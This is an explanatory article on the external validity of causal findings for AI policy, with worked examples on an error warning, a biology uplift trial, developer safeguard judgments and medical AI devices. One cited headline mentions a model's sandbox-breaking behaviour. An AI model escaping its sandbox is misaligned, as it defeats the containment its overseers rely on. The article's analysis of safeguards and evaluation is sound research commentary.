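# External validity: when local causal findings can justify wider AI measures

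## What makes a causal finding local, and what a wider measure asks of it

External validity is the degree to which a cause-and-effect relationship found in one study also holds for other people, in other settings, with other versions of the treatment, and at later dates. Researchers in education and development economics have argued about it for decades, because governments often want to do nationally what a trial did in a handful of schools or villages. The same question now comes up with artificial intelligence, where companies and public bodies use trials and laboratory tests to justify rules and design changes that apply far beyond what the evidence covers.

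In an invented example, a company sells an AI assistant for office work that sometimes gets figures wrong. The company writes a short warning, "check these figures before you use them", which appears above any answer that contains numbers. It enrols 10,000 of its users, randomly assigns half of them to see the warning, and counts the faulty documents both groups send out over four weeks. Users without the warning send out 12 faulty documents in every 100, and users with it send out 9. A regulator reads the result and proposes to require the warning on every AI assistant in the country.

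The warning is the intervention, which is what the company changed to see its effect. The regulator's proposal is a measure, a wider action based on the study. The measure's target is the people, systems, settings and period it would cover.

The causal effect of the warning on one user is the difference between the mistakes that user made with it and the mistakes the same user would have made without it in the same four weeks. Nobody can observe both, so Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe the central task of causal research as building a reasonable stand-in for the outcome that didn't happen. Here the stand-in is the comparison group, the 5,000 users who saw no warning. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be alike in skill, workload and everything else, apart from chance differences,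 and the gap of 3 is hard to attribute to anything but the warning. This is the appeal of a randomised trial. If users had chosen for themselves, the careful ones might have switched the warning on, and the gap could have come from their carefulness rather than the warning.

The figure of 3 is an average effect, which can hide differences between groups of users. Suppose half of the users were new to the assistant and half had used it for years. Suppose also that the warning cut faulty documents from 18 in 100 to 11 among new users but raised them from 6 to 7 among experienced users, because people who used to check every answer began to check only those with a warning. Experience is then an effect modifier, a feature that changes the size or sign of an effect. The company's result is correct, but it depends on the trial having equal numbers of new and experienced users. In a country where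 nine in ten users are experienced and both groups react as they did in the trial, the warning would slightly increase the number of faulty documents.

### Internal, construct and external validity

Internal validity concerns whether the warning caused the drop among those 10,000 users. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term, together with external validity, in 1957. Campbell and Stanley developed both ideas for research on teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). They treated internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to.

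Randomisation greatly strengthens internal validity but doesn't guarantee it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some problems specific to AI trials: members of the comparison group may use another AI tool without telling the researchers, or the developer may update the model partway through.

Construct validity is whether a study manipulated and measured the things its conclusion mentions. Suppose the warning also pushed each answer down the screen, so that users had to scroll and took a few seconds longer. If the pause is what reduced mistakes, then "warnings reduce mistakes" misdescribes a real effect, and a law that prescribes the wording will prescribe the part of the intervention that had no effect. The outcome can be misdescribed too, for example if faulty documents became rarer because users gave up on the difficult ones.

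Campbell and Stanley had treated this problem as part of external validity. Campbell and Thomas Cook later separated the two, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell settled on the division that most researchers now use, in which construct validity concerns the labels and external validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds when persons, settings, treatments or outcomes vary. A fourth type covers the statistics. Shadish and colleagues add that questions of external validity can also run from broad to narrow. A parent who reads a large comparison of private and public schools wants to know about one child, and that inference can fail just as badly.

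Researchers also tend to confuse two inferences that Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) distinguish in *External Validity*. Generalising goes from a sample to the population it came from, as when the company draws a conclusion about all of its customers from the 10,000 it enrolled. Transport goes from a study to a population that the sample did not come from, such as hospital staff who use a rival's assistant. Selecting participants at random is a well-understood way to support generalising. Random selection differs from random assignment, and few studies do both. The company assigned its users at random but enrolled whoever was easiest to reach.

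Even careful sampling of the company's customers cannot show whether the finding holds for the hospital staff. Transporting the finding to them requires assumptions about how the two populations differ, and the formulas for doing so, where they exist, start from such assumptions. The regulator needs inferences about both groups. Almost every measure involves some transport, because a rule applies to next year's users and no trial can have sampled them. As Findley and colleagues observe, nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study.

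### The ways a finding can be local

A local finding is a causal effect established for particular units, treatment versions, outcomes, settings and dates, so all experimental findings are local. Shadish and colleagues call most experiments "highly localized and particularistic", with one setting, one version of the treatment, a convenience sample and a date that is soon in the past. Studies differ in which of these limits matters, and studies of AI have a few that did not arise in the older literature.

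The most familiar limit on a causal finding is who took part in the study. Campbell and Stanley imagine nine school systems turning a researcher down before a tenth accepts. The tenth almost certainly has higher morale and less fear of inspection than the rest, and a teaching method may succeed there for that reason. They wanted researchers to report how many schools had refused. Similarly, a company that volunteers to test a warning about errors probably differs from companies that would refuse, and the warning may work there because of those differences.

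A subtler limit appears when researchers can encourage people to take up an intervention but cannot control who receives it. Suppose the company left the warning optional and e-mailed a random half of its users an invitation to switch it on. The warning ends up on for 40% of the invited users and for 10% of the uninvited, who find the setting by themselves. Economists call the invitation an instrument because it changes who gets the intervention and, ideally, affects the outcome in no other way. If the invited half sends out 1.5 fewer faulty documents per 100 than the uninvited half, the whole difference must come from the 30% of users whose behaviour the e-mail changed, so the effect among them is 5 fewer per 100. This is the local average treatment effect, the average effect on those whose behaviour the instrument changed.

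The calculation assumes that nobody switched the warning off because the e-mail irritated them, and that the e-mail itself did not make people more careful. Campbell and Stanley raised the second concern in 1963 about invitations to remedial reading classes. Comparing only the keen users with the entire comparison group does not solve the problem. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) found larger gains among pupils who answered more of an AI tutor's questions, but did not interpret the pattern as causal, because motivated pupils both answer more questions and learn more.

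An estimand is the exact quantity a study estimates, including for whom and compared with what. The local average treatment effect is a legitimate estimand, but it is poorly suited to the regulator's decision. A legal requirement would show the warning to the 60% who ignored the invitation, and the study contains no evidence about how they would react.

Cutoffs limit a finding in a similar way. If the company shows the warning only to accounts with a past-error score of 50 or more, users at 49 and 51 are nearly identical except that only those at 51 see the warning. Comparing them can give a credible causal estimate without randomisation, but the estimate is for users with scores near 50. Very careless users at 90 and very careful ones at 10 may respond quite differently.

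A causal finding is also tied to the version tested and the date of the test. Harrison and colleagues describe educational AI as a "moving intervention". By the time a trial is published, the model, the interface and the way teachers use the product may all have changed, so a sound estimate may describe something schools no longer have. They do not conclude that every update makes earlier findings irrelevant. The underlying model changes quickly, functions such as feedback on answers change more slowly, and the teaching purpose may hardly change at all. The office warning could keep the same wording through several updates and still lose its effect. If the next version of the assistant makes a third as many errors, users will mostly see the warning above correct figures, and they may stop reading it.

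In some studies, the sample consists of prompts instead of people. Suppose a developer adds one line to a model's standing instructions, runs 500 test questions with and without it, and finds that the model admits uncertainty more often with the line. The effect has been measured only on those 500 prompts, which might all be short, in English and at the start of a fresh conversation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites language models' sensitivity to prompts and test settings as one reason for caution. Another is that in open-ended use, the next input depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer and the design of the interface, so a tester cannot simply list the range of inputs in advance. That range is easier to list for a narrow task such as sorting invoices.

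Finally, a finding can be local to one component of a network. If a researcher switches off one small unit in a model and the model stops flagging doubtful figures, the unit evidently mattered in that network, with everything else intact, on the inputs tested. The experiment doesn't show whether another model has a matching unit, or whether this unit would do the same job after further training.

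### What the measure reaches

Findings like these can lead to three kinds of measure. The first is a public rule, such as the regulator's requirement. The second is a developer's safeguard, which a company can adopt without any law, such as putting the warning on all of its own products or adding a filter that holds back suspicious figures. The third is a change the company makes to the model, through further training or steering (altering the model's internal activations while it runs), so that the assistant hedges doubtful figures with no message on the screen.

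Each kind of measure requires the evidence to generalize in a different way. A public rule covers firms and users that no single company can study, and because legislators revise laws slowly, it has to keep working across many model versions. A safeguard stays inside one company, which can test it on its own traffic and withdraw it quickly if it misfires, but may well use it in products and languages that the trial left out. Evidence for a change to a model has to generalize across inputs, because the change may affect the model's behavior on any prompt, including those nobody thought to test.

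### Why a sound trial can be a poor reason for a wide measure

Randomisation removes one source of error but not the others. Findley and colleagues divide the gap between a study's estimate and the true effect in the target into parts that arise inside the study, such as non-random assignment, and parts that arise outside it, such as an unrepresentative sample or a treatment that differs from the one of interest. The outside parts are not necessarily smaller. Findley and colleagues imagine an aid agency that picks the villages where its programme works best and then randomises perfectly among them. Advice to expand the programme based on that study could do as much harm as advice based only on a correlation.

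Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, illustrate the point with an invented trial. A research group finds that postcards threatening a fine bring more people to jury service in one Californian county. It publishes the claim that enforcement messages raise turnout, then repeats the trial in the richer county next door and finds no effect. The group concludes that affluence explains the difference, but this is another guess. It was also unclear whether the threat caused the increase in the first county, because the threatening postcard was longer too. They argue that a general causal claim needs internal, construct and external validity together, and that internal validity has no priority.

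That directly challenges Campbell and Stanley's "minimum". For anyone judging a measure, Esterling and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. It still makes sense to check the trial early, because if it was botched there may be no effect to generalize, but even a sound trial doesn't settle the regulator's question.

A measure's effect can also change when it is applied widely, and comparing users will not reveal this. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, gives the example of job training that helps a few workers get skilled jobs but cannot help everyone when those jobs are scarce. The office warning was a novelty in one product, and its effect could weaken if the regulator's rule meant people saw it dozens of times a day.

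Some differences between study and target should not stop a measure. Shadish and colleagues argue that policymakers should worry mostly about modifiers that reverse an effect. Policymakers can accept a policy that helps some groups more than others, so long as it rarely harms anyone, and tailoring it to every subgroup is expensive. By that standard, the finding that experienced users in the office trial made more mistakes with the warning than without it matters far more than a finding that the benefit was 7 in one branch and 4 in another.

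More research is nearly always needed, so saying so does little to settle these doubts. Campbell and Stanley accept David Hume's argument that logic never fully justifies a generalisation. A trial demonstrates its effect only under the conditions in which it was run, including even the barometric pressure, and researchers guess from experience which conditions they can ignore. A second trial at another company would improve that guess, but researchers would still have to make one.

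Campbell and Stanley describe a school principal who must decide, with little knowledge either way, whether to keep an old textbook or adopt a revised one. The principal could keep the old book when the new one is better, or switch when it is not. The two mistakes differ in how much they affect spending, complaints and the quality of teaching. Without evidence on the teaching, money and complaints tend to dominate the decision, and the old book stays for another year. A regulator who waits for a further trial is likewise choosing another year of assistants without the warning. Waiting also makes evidence about AI less useful, because the company may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends.

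## Comparing the study with the proposed measure

The first step in judging a measure is to describe the finding and the measure in the same terms, in a two-column table, and mark every difference. Researchers usually report exactly who took part in a trial, while people who draft a measure often write only "users". This difference is easy to miss until someone has to fill in both columns.

Shadish and colleagues let a causal relationship vary along four of the terms: the population, the treatment, the outcome and the context. The treatment includes whatever the comparison group had instead. Time and scale could count as context, but they have their own rows because, with AI systems, they differ so much between a study and a measure.

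The office trial showed the warning to 5,000 customers of one company for four weeks. The regulator's proposal covers everyone who uses any assistant, in hospitals and schools as well as offices, for as long as the law is in force. Only the warning's wording is certain to stay the same. The outcome of interest may also differ, because the regulator presumably cares about the harm wrong figures cause, and one wrong dose can do more harm than fifty wrong invoices.

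Each difference then needs a second mark to show whether the study included any cases of that kind. The office trial had both new and experienced users, so the regulator can calculate an adjusted result for a country with a different mix. The trial had no hospital staff, so to apply the result to them, the regulator needs either a new study or a good argument that hospitals don't differ in any way that affects the result.

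It also matters which part of the finding the measure relies on. If the warning has almost no drawbacks, the regulator only needs to know that it reduces mistakes elsewhere too. If it takes every user a few seconds a day, the reduction also has to be about as large elsewhere, which is harder to defend. Before removing a protection, the regulator needs to know that some effect is no larger than a set limit, and small trials are bad at showing that.

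### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

A human uplift study tests how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Developers and governments increasingly use such studies to decide how strictly to guard a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study on laboratory biology.

The study recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the day, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five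 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations and block dangerous requests. The AI group therefore had freer access to help than ordinary customers would have.

Suppose that in December 2026 a company proposes to switch off the biology classifiers on its public model. It argues that AI access made no difference to novices even without classifiers, so the classifiers only hinder legitimate scientists. A reader could easily draw the same conclusion from the headline result.

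### Reading the null result

A null result means the researchers did not detect a difference. It is good evidence against an important difference only if the study would probably have detected one.

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, which taken alone would mean that AI access lowered the completion rate by about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, the completion rate with AI could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17% within that range. The result is therefore compatible with AI being a serious hindrance, and also with AI multiplying the completion rate by more than two and a half. Only nine people finished in total. If two more members of the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have suggested a small benefit.

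The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculate that, with the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise completion to about 12%.

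A company that wants to rely on a null result should therefore name the largest increase it would tolerate, preferably before the trial, and check whether the whole interval lies below it. If the limit is a 1.5-fold increase, the upper end of this interval is well above it. Someone who would tolerate any increase below threefold could cite the trial as support, but only for these people and models. Even if both groups had finished at the same rate, the researchers would have needed roughly 660 people in each group to bring the upper end down to 1.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests this approach, called equivalence testing, for claims that an effect is absent or small. It also warns against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect without considering power and precision.

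The same paper contains a second analysis that leans the other way. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. For a "typical" task of this kind, it gives a ratio of 1.42 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence the estimate is 1.32, from 0.69 to 2.35. (That 2.62 appears as an upper limit twice is a coincidence, since one figure concerns finishing three particular tasks and the other a single hypothetical task.)

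The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis afterwards, and it depends on the tasks having something in common. Other results also suggest that AI helped. On one core task, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21. These results don't prove that AI helped with the whole sequence, but anyone who cites 0.79 as evidence that it didn't help should also explain them.

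The trial showed that mid-2025 chatbots could not get most beginners through this work in eight weeks. Even with unguarded models and a fully equipped laboratory, 73 of 77 people failed to finish. Such models were already beating experts on written biology tests, but those scores did not mean that the practical barrier was gone.

### Who took part, and what they used

The company's proposal would apply to everyone with an account, including trained biologists and organised teams. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so the trial has no data on skilled users. They found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but they checked this only on the cell culture task, and nearly all the participants had little experience.

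Researchers can't recruit actual attackers for a trial, so they use stand-ins such as students or working professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. This is one of the difficulties described in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run human uplift studies. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. An actual attacker might persist for anywhere from a week to a year, depending on how careless or determined they are.

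Paskov and colleagues sort what they heard into nine challenges:

- tasks that cover only some of the possible routes to harm
- the choice of a comparison group
- recruitment of the right people
- differences in skill with AI
- models that change during a study
- leakage of AI help into the comparison group
- participants' expectations of AI
- secrecy about methods
- interpretation of results across models and over time

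The list records practitioners' worries but doesn't measure how often each problem spoils a study. Of the 53 people the team approached, 37 did not take part. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and Hong and another member of the laboratory team are among the paper's co-authors. The interviewees did have plenty of experience, though, and discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly on biology, with a median of 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues also call the term "uplift" a misnomer because some of these trials, including one that the evaluation group METR ran with software developers, found no improvement.

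The population's skill with AI will change over time. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and perhaps a good deal after six months of practice. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have done better. But the participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so it would be rash to assume that practice alone would have had a large effect.

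The models are a more obvious difference. One interviewee described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, while the researchers lost access to the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues point out that such a change does less damage if it reaches all participants at the same time. The comparison between groups can then remain fair, but the estimate describes a changing system rather than one fixed model. The models also changed in the laboratory, where the AI group received OpenAI's GPT-5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks. The company's proposal concerns a successor to these models, released more than a year later.

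The trial and the proposed measure have very different comparison conditions. Hong and colleagues compared unguarded AI with no AI. The company would replace guarded AI with unguarded AI, and nobody in the trial used a guarded model. If the classifiers blocked every useful answer on the subject, having guarded AI would be much like having none, and the trial would have tested roughly the right contrast. If they let a lot of useful help through, switching them off would add less than the full effect of AI access. That favours the company, but it isn't enough to support its argument, because the full effect is so uncertain, and for current models unknown.

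What people can do without the company's model also changes. As free models improve and AI becomes part of ordinary search, a group with "the internet alone" resembles fewer and fewer real people. If evaluators compare each new model only with what was available just before it, every increase can look small while the total becomes large, a danger one interviewee compared to a frog in slowly heating water. A report of uplift should name its reference point, and a company that wants to know how far capabilities have moved since 2025 has to keep comparing new models with what was available then.

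### The outcome people measured and the outcome people want

Hong and colleagues measured whether novices completed certain tasks, but the company, or at least the public, cares about whether people cause serious harm. The tasks differ from a real attempt in ways that could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and set each task separately, so finishing the core tasks would not show that someone could complete a whole project. But they could not measure how much AI helps with the parts they left out, and AI may help more with those parts than with the manual work.

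For this reason, testing one route provides little evidence about the others. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to narrow the possible routes to study anything, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Even a very large trial of these five tasks, with a narrow interval around 1, would leave open whether AI helps a skilled team or helps someone pursue a different kind of weapon, because adding participants only makes the estimate for the tested route more precise.

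Medicine has the same problem in a less secretive form, and researchers can count how often it occurs. In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without having to show that patients live longer or recover better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found registered trials linked to 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. In 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient health. Three measured the process of care, such as its efficiency, and three measured what happened to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

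Three may be an undercount, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links on the FDA's own summary pages, which may not list every trial, and classified each trial only by its main outcome. The lack of a trial also doesn't mean that a device fails to help. But a few missed trials would not change the overall finding, because the gap between 1,357 and 3 is so large.

A diagnostic program can be accurate without improving anyone's health. Suppose a program finds small tumours on scans more reliably than radiologists do. Patients benefit only if doctors notice the alert and act on it, and if treating the tumour earlier makes a difference. A hospital that buys the program to save lives is relying on all of this, but a study of accuracy tests only whether the program finds tumours. In a comparison table, the hospital should list "tumours found" as the study's outcome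 and "deaths" as its own, even if the manufacturer calls both "performance".

### Setting, time and scale

The laboratory trial took place at one well-equipped site. The researchers blocked e-mail and messaging and forbade participants to post questions online, so help from others did not affect the comparison. Outside the trial, a person might lack a laboratory but have a knowledgeable friend. Lacking a laboratory makes success less likely than in the trial, while having the friend makes it more likely, and the trial cannot show which effect is larger.

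The trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for an experiment but short compared with a policy that has no end date. It ended on August 22, 2025, more than fourteen months before Anthropic released its newest models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when developers add better tools and interfaces.

Even if everything else matched, the difference in scale would be a problem. Everybody in the trial had agreed to attempt the tasks, so the researchers could estimate how AI access changes the chance of success among people who try. Switching off classifiers for millions of users could also change how many people try, which the trial did not measure. If attempts doubled while the success rate stayed the same, successes would double too, so a correct null result on the success rate would not rule out an increase in successes.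 Users can also share whatever works, which the participants had little opportunity to do.

### How Anthropic has judged its newer models

The trial covers only older models, so the company's proposal depends heavily on what newer ones can do. Anthropic publishes its judgments of whether its own models reach two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

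In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but judged that it had not reached the higher one. The company said its judgment on the higher threshold was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions in its *System Card* for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. It wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way about the lower threshold, so it assumed the model had reached it and kept the corresponding safeguards.

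In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Both complaints are fair. Without a stated trigger for the threshold, outsiders cannot check how the test results led to the decision, just as they cannot interpret a null result from a trial that states no tolerable limit.

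These are a developer's judgments about its own products, and they rely more on expert ratings and automated tests than on randomised trials. But they concern the right models, and the higher threshold concerns a kind of user whom Hong and colleagues did not study. It would be odd for the company to set these judgments aside in favour of a more rigorous result about models more than a year older.

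Anthropic has loosened its biology safeguards without removing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut blocked biology requests to its public model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial research can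 apply for Mythos.

Reducing the classifiers' false alarms requires different evidence from switching them off. A developer mainly needs to know whether the adjusted classifier still catches dangerous requests, and can test this directly on a large collection of dangerous and harmless ones. The laboratory trial provides almost no evidence about this.

The trial is weak support for the company's proposal. It doesn't rule out a large effect even among the novices and models it covered, and it has no data on skilled users or current models. It doesn't support keeping the classifiers either, since it found no clear increase in success from AI and didn't test a model with safeguards. The case for keeping them has to rest on the judgments about newer models and on how bad a mistake would be.

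### Writing down the scope

Much of this confusion would be less likely if researchers reported findings in a fixed form. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a template for stating the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the human outcome, the comparison condition, the study period, and the point beyond which readers would need more evidence. For the laboratory trial, it would read roughly as follows. Among 153 novices around Boston, the rate of completing three core tasks over eight weeks was 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) for those assigned to unguarded mid-2025 models plus the internet as for those assigned to the internet alone. Extending this to trained users, later models or complete projects requires more evidence.

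Under the guidelines, researchers should also define the target population separately from the sample, describe that population's expertise and skill with AI, and state where nobody should apply the finding. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond its evidence. For example, "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" leaves out the model, period, comparison and interval. The guidelines are a workshop proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, but filling in the template takes a researcher one paragraph.

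The table below compares the laboratory trial with the invented proposal and gives the comparison condition its own row. Readers can reuse the table by replacing the second and third columns, then redoing the last two from scratch.

| Term | Laboratory trial, summer 2025 | Proposal, December 2026: switch off biology classifiers on a public model | Did the trial include such cases? | What would narrow the gap |
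|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 153 paid volunteers near Boston, nearly all novices, with four hours of AI training | Every user, including trained biologists, teams and people with years of AI practice | Novices yes, skilled users no | Trials with trained participants and practised AI users |
| Treatment | Leading mid-2025 models without classifiers, plus the internet | A late-2026 model without classifiers | No | The same tasks with the current model |
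| Comparison | The internet alone | The same late-2026 model with classifiers on | No | A trial group that uses the guarded model |
| Outcome | Completion of three core tasks: 5.2% against 6.6%, ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Serious harm by any route | One partial route | Tests of other routes, and a tolerable limit set in advance |
| Context | One equipped laboratory, with no outside help | Any setting, with or without equipment and colleagues | No | Studies that vary equipment and access to other people |
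| Time | Eight weeks, ending August 22, 2025 | From December 2026, with no end date | No | A repeat for each major model, and an expiry date |
| Scale | 77 people with AI access, all of whom had agreed to try | Millions of users, an unknown number of whom would try | No | Monitoring of attempts during a limited release |

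## Checking that the cause can work the same way in the new setting

The setting of a study usually differs from the setting of a measure in more ways than anyone can investigate. Hospital staff, for example, have different training, shifts and software from the office workers in the warning trial. To decide which differences matter, the regulator needs to know how the warning reduces mistakes and whether it could work the same way on a hospital ward.

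In *Knowing what we are talking about*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2013) argues that a result from one place is evidence about another only if the intervention can play the same causal role in both places and the new place has a complete set of support factors for at least some of the people there. Support factors are the conditions the intervention needs in order to work.

Suppose the warning works by prompting people to check a figure against the original document. On one ward, staff read the assistant's answers but have no time to look anything up. The warning could work there in principle, but the staff need time to check, a missing support factor that hiring another nurse might supply. On another ward, the software copies the assistant's figures straight into patient records and nobody sees the screen, so the warning would have no causal role there even with more staff.

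### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright's collection *Evidence* includes a chapter, written with Jeremy Hardie, that sets the argument out in full. A sound prediction needs three premises:

1. The intervention played a positive causal role in the study.
2. It can play the same causal role in the target.
3. Once the measure is in force, at least some people in the target have the support factors.

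The argument concludes only that the measure will help some people in the target. The measure may still harm others, or do harm on average. Even this modest conclusion needs every premise. Cartwright and Hardie point out that an argument with nine true premises and one false one gives its conclusion no support at all, rather than making it 90% probable. A good trial supplies only the first premise. The official schemes for ranking evidence, which usually put randomised trials at or near the top, grade only how well researchers have established that premise, not the other two.

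A simple equation shows what a trial leaves out. For each person *i*, Cartwright and Hardie write the outcome *y* as

y(i) = a₁ + a₂y₀(i) + a₃b(i)x(i) + a₄z(i)

where *y₀* is the person's starting level, *x* is the intervention, *z* covers causes that act separately from it, and the *a*'s are constants. The support factors are in *b*. Because *b* multiplies *x*, the intervention does nothing for a person whose *b* is zero. In an ideal randomised trial the other terms balance out between the groups. If *x* is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, the difference between the groups is a₃ times the average of *b*.

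Suppose the warning prevents 5 faulty documents in every 100 for people who can look a figure up and none for anyone else, leaving aside the users it made careless. If 60% of the company's users can look figures up, the trial will show a drop of 3 per 100. In a hospital where only 10% of staff can, the drop will be 0.5 per 100, even though the warning works in the same way. The trial's result is only the overall drop of 3. It doesn't include the drop of 5 among people who can look figures up, the share of users who can, or the fact that this ability is the support factor.

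Cartwright, in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, concludes that trials are most attractive where their results are hardest to apply elsewhere. Researchers randomise because they don't know all the causes of an outcome, but to use the result in a new setting they need to know which of those causes helped the intervention and whether the new setting has them too. This seems a little too pessimistic, since researchers often understand an intervention fairly well and randomise to guard against whatever they have missed. But it does explain why a very good trial can give a regulator little guidance about a new setting.

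Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme from the 1990s in rural Tamil Nadu, in southern India. It gave mothers extra food and advice on nutrition, and malnutrition among their children fell. A copy of the programme in Bangladesh also improved what mothers knew, but had little effect on their children's malnutrition. In rural Bangladesh, men usually did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the mothers couldn't act on the advice. Families also often gave a child the extra food instead of the usual meal, which went to somebody else.

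Cartwright and Hardie think the planners had described the cause too specifically. "Educate the mother" was an accurate description of what worked in Tamil Nadu, but "educate whoever controls the food" had a better chance of being true in both places. More abstract descriptions tend to hold more widely, but they give less practical guidance, because somebody still has to find out who controls the food. The right description is also much easier to see once the programme has failed.

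### Why overall similarity is a poor guide

Cartwright and Hardie object to the usual advice that a result will carry over if the target is sufficiently similar to the study population. They say this is too vague to use, since it doesn't specify which similarities count. It is also too demanding, because a planner could expect the same average effect only if both populations had the same support factors in the same proportions, which almost never happens.

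Cartwright and Hardie illustrate this with Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave high-rise public housing. A team reporting its results warned that, strictly speaking, they applied only to people who lived in such housing in the mid-1990s, had some interest in moving and were organised enough to apply. Anyone extending the results would need families with similar homes and motives. Cartwright and Hardie reply that if the results reach no further than that, the study may not have been worth doing. They also ask why the team's list of characteristics leaves out the cities where the families lived. Nobody can tell which characteristics matter without some idea of how moving helped.

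If only users who can look figures up benefit from the warning, a company should show it mainly to them or make looking figures up easier. It should not try to reproduce the study's mix of people by matching the trial's 60%.

Similarity between settings is enough when an effect is huge, but few AI measures have effects that large. In *Against external validity*, the philosopher Julian Reiss (2018) accepts that people can safely generalise the finding that parachutes prevent injury, because the effect outweighs any differences between human bodies.

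A reviewer on a World Bank blog had a more practical complaint, that Cartwright and Hardie's book has little on how to discover the support factors. For example, it doesn't discuss experiments on individual mechanisms or differences in effect between groups. But the reviewer liked one of their suggestions, the pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that their measure has already failed and work out what went wrong.

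### Mechanism mapping

Williams (2017), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, offers a procedure that one official can carry out at a desk in an afternoon or an agency can spread over months of consultation. The official first writes out the chain of steps from the measure to the final outcome. The official then notes the assumption each step depends on, whether it holds in the new setting, and the evidence for that judgement.

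For Bangladesh, the chain starts with money and potential workers, then moves to buying food and training staff, and then to delivering food and advice. Mothers then learn about nutrition, use the food for themselves and their infants, and become better nourished. Williams finds that the assumptions behind five of these six steps held in Bangladesh, as they had in Tamil Nadu, but the assumption that mothers control the household's food did not. The map therefore shows where the programme would fail and which part to redesign.

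A setting has too many features to list, so the official has to choose which assumptions to write down. Williams suggests starting with things that nearly always matter, such as money, social norms and the competence of the organisation in charge, and then adding any others that the steps in the chain depend on. The official can split a doubtful step into smaller ones, and can also draw a second map that ends in a harm instead of a benefit, to check whether the target setting has the conditions for a side effect.

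The method depends on someone knowing the target setting well. In 2015 Zimbabwe adopted an HIV treatment that had worked better than the older drugs in several randomised trials. One of its drugs can cause hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a particular genetic variant, which is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwean scientists had already identified the problem, but the decision-makers did not use their work.

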